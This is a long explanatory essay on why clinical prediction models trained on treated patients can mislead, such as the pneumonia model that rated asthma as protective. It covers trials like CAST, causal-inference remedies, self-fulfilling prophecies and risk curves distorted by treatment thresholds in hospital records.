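An expert prior can be wrong even when almost everyone in a field shares it. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives. Clinicians in the 1980s and 1990s were optimistic about preventing sudden death this way, according to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*.

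The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms, and tried them on one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, where the researchers assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked in everyone who entered, by the measure doctors had been watching.

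The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused them.

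CAST is a good reason to distrust plausible medical explanations, including the intensive-care explanation of the asthma pattern. But it gives little support for relying on a predictive model to make treatment decisions. A model trained on heart patients before the trial would have correctly learned that extra beats predict death, which doctors already knew. Their mistake was to conclude that removing the beats would remove the danger, and they would have found nothing in the model to correct it.

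Experts can also apply a trial's findings too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors later extended the warning to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied.

CAST is one dramatic case, and a systematic count gives a better idea of how often established practice fails. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, which are practices that turn out in randomized trials to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They reviewed 3,017 trials published in three leading journals, mostly between 2003 and 2017. Of these, 1,644 tested existing practices, and 415 of those looked like reversals. The researchers excluded 19 because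 systematic reviews contradicted them, leaving 396, or 24% of the trials of existing practices.

One of the 396 is about tight thigh-length stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't wear them. The stockings group also had more adverse events, 5% compared with 1%.

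The 24% isn't the chance that a given medical belief is wrong. Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews were inconclusive for 109 of the 396, and another 78 had no review. The count also concerns practices such as drugs, operations and screening, whereas the belief that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous is about risk. The study by Gennatas and colleagues offers a closer comparison, because its clinicians overestimated the risk of being over 80. A model that followed them would have made the same mistake.

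### Patterns that taught experts something

A stronger argument for leaving a surprising pattern in place is that experts may learn from it. For example, Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients do, and the damage that radiologists find on X-rays explains little of the difference. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Or radiologists may be looking for the wrong things, since the standard scale for grading osteoarthritis (wear and damage in the joint) comes from decades-old research on white British populations.

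In 2021 a team of computer scientists and economists tested these explanations with a neural network. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain each patient reported, rather than the radiologist's grade, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

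The team checked whether the network had done this by recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and inferring pain from that. The network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race. When the team retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained much less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients. So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grade misses. An expert who trusted the grade might have insisted that knees with the same grade get the same score, which would have kept the network from using those signs.

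The finding is weaker as a guide to treatment. In the team's simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade to choose candidates for knee surgery doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this part speculative. They did not observe how surgeons decide, and they could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. The network's score also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Predicting who is in pain may well identify people whom surgery would help, but the network learned nothing about how much patients improved after surgery.

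Chess offers a case where experts tried to learn from a machine directly. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the network's internal activity along the line of play it preferred with its activity along an inferior line, and looked for the simplest pattern that separated them:

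minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are lists of numbers that record the activity on the preferred and inferior lines, and v is the pattern, a list of weights. Making ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the sizes of the weights) small pushes most of the weights to zero. Each v is a candidate concept. The researchers eliminated 97.6% of the candidates by keeping only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's own.

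*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an experiment with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. One player improved from none of 12 to five, another only from six of 16 to seven of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

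In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king. Because of that weakness, White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally regard as a bad trade. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

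The experiment had no control group, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and that the later puzzles may have been easier. They call the study a proof of concept. Another program provides some evidence that what makes play strong can differ from human ideas about chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level network encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50–65%. Forcing such a network to keep to human concepts throughout might make it play worse, though they did not show that the deeper layers contain anything a person could use.

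Unlike any hospital model, AlphaZero could also try an unusual move and play the game to the end to find out who won, millions of times over. Its counterintuitive moves have therefore already passed the kind of test that was never applied to the asthma rule, because the pneumonia model had only the records of what doctors chose to do.

Successes like these are also easier to remember than the patterns that proved wrong. Most of the unfamiliar relationships in Liu and Yang's stroke data did not hold in later patients. That is a reason to test a surprising pattern before relying on it, although the knee study shows what an expert could lose by deleting it untested.

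### Letting people adjust the model a little

People may not use a model if they can't adjust its output. They often abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the researchers allowed only very small changes. Participants seemed to want some control over the forecast, but not to care much how much they had.

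A hospital that wants accurate forecasts of deaths on its wards might benefit from letting doctors change each prediction by up to, say, two percentage points. Their changes might make some predictions worse, but the limit would keep the harm small, and the hospital would gain if the doctors would otherwise ignore the model. The same limit would be dangerous if the hospital used the predictions to decide whom to admit. A doctor could raise an asthmatic's predicted risk from 9% to 11% but no further, even if the patient's risk if sent home were 20%.

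## The case for changing the question instead

Whether or not people edit the asthma curve, they are working with a model of what happened to patients in hospital. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that this is the source of the problem. The 1990s team wanted to predict survival at home but had data on survival with the usual hospital care. It assumed the two would be similar for low-risk patients. If the doctors were right, that assumption was badly wrong for asthmatics.

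On this view, changing the asthma weight by hand leaves the cause of the problem in place. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable 2015 model with exposing the problem, but they classify the episode as "Application to the Wrong Question", one of six reasons they give for clinical models failing in use. They also complain that later writers, who cited only the 2015 paper, blamed machine learning for missing the medical context. The model had predicted deaths among hospital patients, as the researchers had trained it to do.

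Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, had already made a similar objection to "repairing" the pneumonia model. They see the asthma pattern as one case of a general problem, since any model fitted to records of treated patients also learns their clinicians' treatment habits.

### Two different probabilities

Statisticians express the difference with potential outcomes. A patient's potential outcome for each possible treatment is whether they would die if treated that way, whether at home, on a ward or in intensive care. The records show only the outcome of the treatment they received. X stands for what the doctors know about a patient, A for the treatment the patient received, Y for whether they died, and Y(a) for whether they would die under treatment a.

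An ordinary model estimates P(Y | X), the probability that a patient like this one died. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs P(Y(home) | X), the probability that a patient like this one would die at home. That is its target question, meaning the exact quantity a decision needs, including which treatment it assumes. (Statisticians call it the estimand.)

The ordinary model's probability is an average over treatments:

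P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × P(Y | A = a, X)

Each weight P(A = a | X) is the share of patients with characteristics X who received treatment a, which reflects doctors' habits. If doctors change their habits, P(Y | X) changes too, even if the disease and the treatments stay the same.

Recording the treatment doesn't fully solve the problem. P(Y | A = a, X) is the death rate among patients doctors chose for treatment a, and those patients may have been sicker than the rest. This rate equals P(Y(a) | X) only if X includes every confounder, meaning every fact that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

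### An invented hospital

Suppose that the true risks of death from pneumonia are as follows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | At home | On a ward | In intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| No asthma | 10% | 8% | 5% |

Doctors put 90% of asthmatics in intensive care and 10% on a ward. For everyone else they do the reverse. Within each group they choose at random, and they send nobody home. The death rates in the records are then

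asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 12% = 6.6%

no asthma: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.7%

A model fitted to these records learns that asthma lowers the risk of death, although in all three places asthmatics are more likely to die than other patients.

If a tenth of the patients have asthma, deleting the asthma term gives everybody a predicted risk of about 7.6%. This removes the counterintuitive association but reduces the error for asthmatics at home only from 13.4 percentage points to 12.4. Flipping the sign of the term would raise their predicted risk to about 9%, still less than half of the true 20%.

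The prediction for people without asthma was also wrong. Suppose the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. With either the original model or the edited one, it would send home all of its next 1,000 patients. About 110 would die, compared with 76 under the old care, and 21 of the 34 extra deaths would be among people without asthma. Experts who search the model for surprising curves won't find this error, because the prediction for people without asthma matches what they expect.

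Better statistics can't recover the right answers from these records either. A second hospital could be identical except that its asthmatics would have a 7% risk at home. Since neither hospital sends anyone home, their records would look alike, and any method would give the same answer for both, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Saying which treatment the risk assumes

The cheapest remedy is to write the treatment into the question before building the model. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, describe four ways to do this when some patients start a treatment later on. They applied all four to 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old whose blood is filtered by a machine, they estimated these chances over ten years:

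| What the estimate covers | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| Death, with transplants as available as they were then | about 43% |
| Death before any transplant | about 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | about 95% |
| Death, if nobody received transplants | 59–62% |

A doctor could truthfully give the same patient any of these numbers. But someone who took the 43% for the risk without a transplant would underestimate that risk by at least 16 percentage points. (The model used only age and type of dialysis, and the researchers offer it as an illustration, not for use in clinics.)

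The first three estimates hold only where doctors keep giving transplants to the same kinds of patients. Only the last can help doctors decide whether to give a transplant, and it needs three assumptions. First, the researchers must have measured all the confounders. Second, a patient's risk without a transplant must be the same in the imagined world without transplants as in the real one. This assumption would fail if people lived more carefully once they knew no transplant was coming. Third, the data must include untreated patients of every kind for whom doctors will use the model, a condition known as positivity or overlap. For home care, the pneumonia data don't meet this condition at all.

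Many researchers never say which question they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict how long dialysis patients will live. For five of the models, the developers did not report how they had handled transplants, so nobody can interpret the predictions.

### Treatment as an input

In the invented hospital, some asthmatics were on wards and others were in intensive care. If the records show where each patient was treated, a model that uses location as an input can estimate the risk in each place and help doctors choose between them. This works because the invented doctors chose at random within each group. Real doctors don't choose at random, so the results can be badly misleading when the model learns from real records.

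*The risks of risk assessment* gives an example from New Zealand, where researchers used the records of over 400,000 people to predict heart disease and stroke. For one woman who smokes and takes drugs for high blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the input to say she doesn't take the drugs lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but she should not stop taking them. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the patients' risk. Fitting the model only to people who weren't taking the drugs would give about 8% again, for the same reason.

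A model can also go wrong by including too many variables. In a study of over 17 million adults in the UK, current smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so part of the harm from smoking was probably attributed to those diseases. The researchers had warned against interpreting their model causally, but policy-makers in France at first thought smoking was protective and nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

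An expert would be right to distrust both associations, but flipping their signs by hand wouldn't show how much the drugs help or how harmful smoking is.

Studies also commonly leave out one of the options. A review of prediction models for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found 58 studies, all of which used only patients who had received ECMO. Yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should get it. Like the pneumonia records, their data lack untreated patients, but here the researchers left them out.

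### Giving some patients more weight

Treatment that starts after the prediction causes a further problem. British doctors use the QRISK3 score to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. It predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used data from people who weren't taking statins at the start, but some of them began later. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people soon went on statins and this lowered their risk, which would be a reason to prescribe statins.

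Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, keep people who later started treatment in the data, because dropping them would leave an unusually healthy group. They estimate how likely each person was to receive the treatment they did, given their measurements up to that point, and give more weight to people whose treatment or lack of it was unlikely. For example, if 80% of people with rising cholesterol start statins, each of the 20% who don't counts five times, once for themselves and four times for similar people who did. The researchers also scale the weights to make them less variable. A model fitted to the reweighted data can estimate the risk without treatment.

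The researchers tested this method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two points in time. If doctors treated everyone whose risk without treatment was above 40%, 29.2% of patients would qualify under the reweighted model. The share would be 15.1% under a model with initial treatment as an input, 14.9% under one fitted only to people untreated at the start, and 2.9% under one that ignored treatment. These gaps are large, but treatment in the simulation depended only on recorded facts, so the method's main assumption was true by design. The researchers call unmeasured confounding a significant threat in real records.

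Schulam and Saria tested what happens when such assumptions fail. They built a model that predicts how a patient's health will develop under a chosen series of treatments. They trained this model and an ordinary one on simulated patients, separately for each of three treatment policies, and used each trained version to score the same test patients' risk from 0 to 1. Switching from the first policy to the second changed the ordinary model's scores by 0.083 on average, but the new model's by only 0.001.

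The third policy broke the assumptions, and the new model's scores changed by 0.128. Its ranking of the patients changed more than the ordinary model's did, although it still predicted better (an AUC of 0.829 compared with 0.806). Outside a simulation, nobody can tell from the data alone whether the assumptions hold. Schulam and Saria also applied their model to dialysis in real intensive-care patients, where they could check its predictions only for the treatments the patients received.

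### Borrowing the effect from trials

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so even an ordinary model can estimate the risk under each option. But according to *The risks of risk assessment*, trials are often too small for this and exclude too many kinds of patients.

Researchers can instead fix a treatment's effect at the size measured in trials and fit the rest of the model to ordinary records. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, welcomed this as a pragmatic way to correct for treatment that starts later. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, tried several versions on the records of 4 million people in the UK. They note that a model that estimates the effect of blood-pressure drugs from such records often gets its direction wrong, as in the New Zealand example.

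Fixing a treatment's effect at its trial value overrides a counterintuitive association, much as editing the asthma curve would. But the new value comes from experiments, and it describes the effect of a treatment rather than which kinds of patients are at risk.

The method can count a benefit twice. Suppose a man has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a 10% risk, and a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure cuts the risk by a fifth, to 8%. At his next visit his pressure is 130. The model lowers its estimate by a fifth because of the better reading and by another fifth because he takes the drug, to 6.4%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter the reading from before treatment, which here is 140.

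Fixing effects also makes a model fit the records less well. When the researchers fixed the effects of several risk factors, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.005. They cut it to 0.001 by splitting the model in two. The first part is fitted to the records without fixed effects and predicts a person's risk at their first visit, so it can use taking blood-pressure drugs as a sign of past trouble. The second part uses causal estimates to work out how later changes alter the risk. An insurer could use the first part alone, but a doctor choosing a treatment would need both.

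The second part relies on the researchers knowing how each treatment affects the outcome. They also assume that the same reduction in blood pressure prevents the same amount of disease, whichever treatment produces it. Good calibration can't confirm either assumption, because calibration only compares predictions with what happened to people under the treatment they chose.

### Accurate models that do harm

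A hospital cannot safely skip all this by checking only whether its model stays accurate in use. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients. They imagine a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it now treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it was helping.

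Some invented numbers show why the model still looks good. Take 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, the slow group does just as well, but only 30 of the fast group survive. When a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, its AUC is the average of two shares, which here are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones:

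before: (70/120 + 50/80) / 2 = 0.60

after: (70/100 + 70/100) / 2 = 0.70

Twenty more people have died, and the AUC has gone up.

The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. Suppose the treatment harms neither group, and the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a good outlook. If everyone used to get it, the change can harm patients with a poor outlook, who lose it. If no one did, the change can help patients with a good outlook, who gain it. In both cases the gap between the groups stays the same or widens, so the AUC never falls, even when the change does harm. In numerical experiments, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 after a harmful change, even without extreme treatment effects.

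The asthma error would probably show up in such a check. If the invented hospital sent only its asthmatics home, the AUC of a model that used only asthma status would fall from 0.51 to 0.43, because the patients it ranked as safest would now be the most likely to die. By then, about 13 more of every 100 asthmatics would have died than before.

In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if its use doesn't change outcomes, either because each group gets the same treatment as before or because the change in treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model was miscalibrated after the hospital started using it, because it predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 30% did. But it would also have been miscalibrated if the hospital had started a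 treatment that saved lives. The researchers therefore recommend a trial that gives a random selection of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

A rule based on predictions can also prevent anyone from discovering that the rule is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it and researchers can't compare treated patients with similar untreated ones.

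*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, as a partial remedy for systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. That leaves less data to learn from, and if most hospitals used such systems, there might be very little left.

Experts can cause harm with an accurate model, too. *2-Step Agent* (2026) mathematically analyzes a decision-maker who uses predictions to update their beliefs about causes and effects. It shows that a calibrated prediction can lead to worse outcomes if the decision-maker starts with a mistaken belief. For example, a doctor who thinks that the asthmatics in the records had ordinary ward care might take their 6.6% death rate as proof that asthmatics need nothing more. Correcting the asthma curve wouldn't fix this doctor's mistaken belief about how the hospital treated its patients.

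### When nobody has the right data

Someone who favours editing the asthma curve can accept all of this and still ask what the hospital should do with the records it has. Reweighting can't help, because the pneumonia data include no patients at home who could be given more weight, and the 1990s team had ruled out a randomized trial. A doctor's rough correction may be the best estimate available. The alternative is not to use the model for this decision. *The risks of risk assessment* mentions that option and suggests reserving such models for purposes like planning care.

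Causal methods also need expert judgment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that researchers can't use the data to test one common assumption, that doctors' decisions depended only on facts recorded at the start. Researchers can check it only by asking those doctors how they choose treatments, which the doctors may know better than they know the size of a risk.

If the hospital has to rely on a guess, it should at least guess the right quantity. Deleting the asthma term in the invented hospital produces a risk of 7.6%, which isn't an asthmatic's risk at home, on a ward, in intensive care or under the usual mixture of these. A doctor could estimate how much going home raises the risk. Suppose they guess that it doubles the risk for asthmatics and raises it by a fifth for everyone else. The predictions become 13% for asthmatics and 9% for everyone else. Both are still too low, but they are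 closer to the true 20% and 10% and above the 8% limit, so the hospital would keep these patients in. Other doctors could also see the guess and dispute it.

The guess could just as easily be too high. If asthmatics actually had a 7% risk at home, as in the second hospital, doubling their predicted risk would fill beds unnecessarily, and the hospital would never discover the mistake from its records. A hospital that trusts its doctors' warning but not their numbers could admit every asthmatic, whatever the model predicts. That would protect the asthmatics, but the hospital would still send other patients home using predictions based on patients it had admitted.

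## How to tell whether treatment produced the association

Most of the arguments so far are based on the doctors' explanation that better care made the asthmatics look safe. If chance or biology produced the pattern instead, the case for editing the model and the right size of the edit both change. The doctors could be right, but effective care can reverse a risk curve only under certain conditions, and an analyst can check for some of them.

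### How care can reverse a risk curve

Let x be a measurement that rises as a disease gets worse. Patients with a given value of x would have a risk of death r₀(x) without some treatment and r₁(x) with it (the averages of their potential outcomes). Doctors give the treatment to a share p(x) of them. As in the invented hospital, the death rate in the records is an average over treatments:

observed risk = (1 − p) r₀ + p r₁

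This is exact if x is the only confounder. As x rises, the observed risk changes at the rate

slope = (1 − p) r₀′ + p r₁′ − p′ (r₀ − r₁)

where a prime marks how fast a quantity changes with x. The first term is the rise in risk among untreated patients, weighted by their share of the total, and the second is the same for treated patients. Both are positive if the disease is getting worse. In the last term, p′ is how quickly doctors step up treatment and r₀ − r₁ is how much the treatment lowers the risk. When sicker patients get more of a treatment that works, this term pulls the curve down, and it can outweigh the other two.

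Some invented numbers for a blood test show how:

| | Test result of 3 | Test result of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if untreated (r₀) | 20% | 30% |
| Risk if treated (r₁) | 10% | 12% |
| Share treated (p) | 20% | 90% |
| Observed risk | 18% | 13.8% |

With or without treatment, a patient with a result of 5 is in more danger than one with a result of 3, yet the observed risk is lower. If everything changes evenly between the two results, the slope at 4, in percentage points per unit, is

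0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 − 0.35 × 14 = −2.1

Worsening disease adds 2.8 points to the observed risk, and the shift towards treatment subtracts 4.9. If the share of treated patients had been growing there by less than 20 percentage points per unit, instead of 35, the observed risk would still have been rising.

The formula also rules out some explanations. If doctors treat the same share of patients at every level, p′ is zero and the treatment can't reverse the curve unless it helps so much more at high levels that r₁ falls. For a reversal, the sicker patients also have to do better with treatment than the milder ones do without it, as they do here (12% against 20%). A weak treatment can't produce a large reversal, because as long as the untreated risk rises with x, the observed risk can't fall by a larger proportion than the treatment reduces risk. For example, a drug that prevents one death in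 ten can't make the observed risk of the sickest patients a third lower than that of milder patients.

### Jumps and reversals in hospital records

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. If they all follow the rule strictly, p jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the observed risk drops abruptly from r₀ to r₁. In the invented example, a strict threshold at 4 would cut the observed risk from 25% to 11%. If they follow the rule loosely, the drop is spread out and the curve has a peak instead.

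In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched hospital records for both shapes. They first fitted GAMs to the pneumonia records from the 1980s.

In these records, the risk of death rose abruptly below a systolic blood pressure of 80. It also climbed quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, then stayed level until 80. This pattern was sharper in men, which the researchers take as a sign that doctors kept to the threshold more strictly with them. For creatinine, another waste product, risk fell above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney trouble. The odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease.

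Lowering the odds of death by 30% reduces a risk of 11% to about 8%. If a history of chest pain doesn't itself protect anyone, extra care that nobody has identified must have had a large effect, preventing more than a quarter of the deaths these patients would otherwise have suffered.

The patterns in the pneumonia records led the researchers to simulate eight cases. They combined four assumptions about how a treatment helps (for example, by capping the risk or by lowering the measurement itself) with strict or loose use of a threshold. The odd shapes that resulted were all jumps or reversals. The simulations show that treatment can produce such shapes, but they don't rule out other causes.

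To search automatically, the researchers then wrote a test for each shape. The test for jumps takes a fitted curve f and makes a second version, f̃, with a straight line in place of the step at one threshold. It then compares how probable the two versions make the actual outcomes Y, given the patients' features X:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large T means that the step fits the outcomes better than the line does. The test for reversals identifies places where the curve rises and then falls. It excludes valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples to see which features of a curve were stable.

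Neither test could have found the asthma pattern. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two values and can't have a peak, and the step between them looks the same whether treatment or biology produced it. To find the pattern, someone has to know beforehand that asthma ought to be dangerous.

### Three generations of intensive-care records

The researchers also compared three versions of MIMIC, a collection of records from one American hospital. They used only intensive care patients, with 24,509 hospital stays in the oldest version, 27,349 in the second and 76,540 in the newest. Some odd features of the risk curves were weaker in the newer data. The steep rise in risk between urea nitrogen levels of 20 and 35 was much smaller, and the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 were smoother, although one at 80 remained.

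The sodium curve had the same odd shape in all three versions. Risk was lowest in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rose on either side, but it started to fall above 150. Patients with sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, after the model accounted for their other recorded features. In the newest records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150. The researchers conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. As with asthma, a hospital that relied on this curve could withhold treatment from the patients who need it most.

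The creatinine curve had become stranger over time. In the newest version, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The second rise fits the treatment explanation better than the first, because the first occurs where risk is highest.

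Lengerich and colleagues write that they separated the effects of treatment from the underlying biological risk, but the main article shows how likely patients were to get each treatment at each level, not a risk curve adjusted for treatment. In terms of the formula, it shows that p′ is positive where the observed risk falls. The explanation also needs r₀ − r₁ to be large enough, which the treatment curves can't establish. Other explanations are possible. For example, some people with very high creatinine may have lived with kidney failure for years, while a moderate level may mean that a gravely ill patient's kidneys have just begun to fail. The researchers acknowledge that only prospective studies can settle what caused these patterns.

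### Using an odd curve to improve care

If treatment did cause a reversal, the curve shows where more patients might benefit from treatment. A threshold is best for survival where r₀ and r₁ are equal, the point above which treatment does more good than harm. Observed risk doesn't jump at a threshold set there. A sudden drop in risk at the threshold means patients just below it would also have benefited, and a sudden rise means doctors are treating people too early.

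Lengerich and colleagues suggest, based on the creatinine curve, that wider use of renal replacement therapy at lower creatinine levels could save lives. A large randomized trial, STARRT-AKI, had already tested a similar approach. Its researchers assigned critically ill patients with sudden kidney injury either to start the therapy within 12 hours or to wait until a complication required it or the injury persisted. *Time to Stop Starting RRT Early in AKI*, a summary from the online journal club NephJC, reports that the patients' creatinine was about 3.5 mg/dL at the start, which is close to the peak of the risk curve.

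Starting renal-replacement therapy early didn't save lives in the trial that Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues (2022) examine in *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*. In the early group, 97% of patients received the therapy, compared with 62% in the other group. After 90 days, 643 of 1,465 patients in the early group and 639 of 1,462 in the other had died, or 44% of each. Among survivors, 10% of the early group still depended on the therapy, compared with 6% of the other group. The researchers combined the results with seven different starting assumptions, some of them optimistic about early treatment. Under all seven, the chance that early treatment lowered mortality by at least four percentage points was 4% or less.

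The trial excluded patients who needed the therapy urgently, so the therapy may still help people with very high creatinine. But it enrolled the patients a lower threshold would affect, those whose doctors were unsure whether to start treatment. It was reasonable to test the idea the curve suggested, but the results for these patients were discouraging.

Even so, an editor should keep a copy of the original curve. Making the creatinine curve monotone, so that a triage system won't give the worst cases too low a priority, also removes the peak that might have led a hospital to examine its treatment rules. Lengerich and colleagues also couldn't have seen the urea curve flatten over the years if the oddities in each model had been smoothed out. The hospital can preserve this information by keeping the unedited model alongside the one it uses. If it imposes a constraint during training, it has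 to train a second model without one.

### The treatment paradox in pregnancy

Care can also flatten a curve without reversing it, when the last term of the slope roughly cancels the other two. *The treatment paradox*, an online guide to the problem, explains that a strong warning sign looks less dangerous than it is when it triggers an effective treatment. Much of the guide comes from a 2016 article by Cheong-See and colleagues about predicting complications in pregnancy.

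Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition whose signs include high blood pressure. A model of complications in women with pre-eclampsia did not identify high blood pressure as a predictor, possibly because women who had it received drugs or delivered early. A doctor who relied on that model would underestimate the risk to a woman with high blood pressure who had not yet been treated. An expert looking for curves that slope the wrong way could easily miss this problem, because the curve for blood pressure would be flat.

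Cheong-See and colleagues assembled a panel of 24 obstetricians, statisticians and other researchers, who considered five ways to deal with the effects of treatment. Hospitals could standardize care so that a given sign always leads to the same treatment, but doctors start drugs at different blood pressures, and women respond to them differently. Researchers could leave out the signs that trigger treatment, but they would lose useful predictors, and other features could act as proxies for those signs. They could include treatment as a predictor, but they would need very large samples if treatment works better for some women than for others. They could estimate each woman's chance of being treated and adjust for it, but a doctor still deciding on treatment would then need that estimate too. Or they could count treatment as a bad outcome, on the grounds that it probably prevented one.

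*Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)* combines two of these. Its models include blood-pressure drugs and magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures, as predictors and count delivery before 34 weeks as a bad outcome. Blood pressure stayed in the final models. But because early delivery counts as a bad outcome, the models partly predict what obstetricians do, as did the sepsis model that the doctor edited in GAM Changer. If obstetricians deliver some babies early out of needless caution, the models will learn to rate similar mothers as high-risk.

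The paradox can also make a finished model look worse than it is. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* tested an app that predicts premature birth partly from the length of the cervix. Doctors may respond to a short cervix with progesterone, which lowers the risk, so some of the app's correct warnings will look like false alarms.

### Checks and how they mislead

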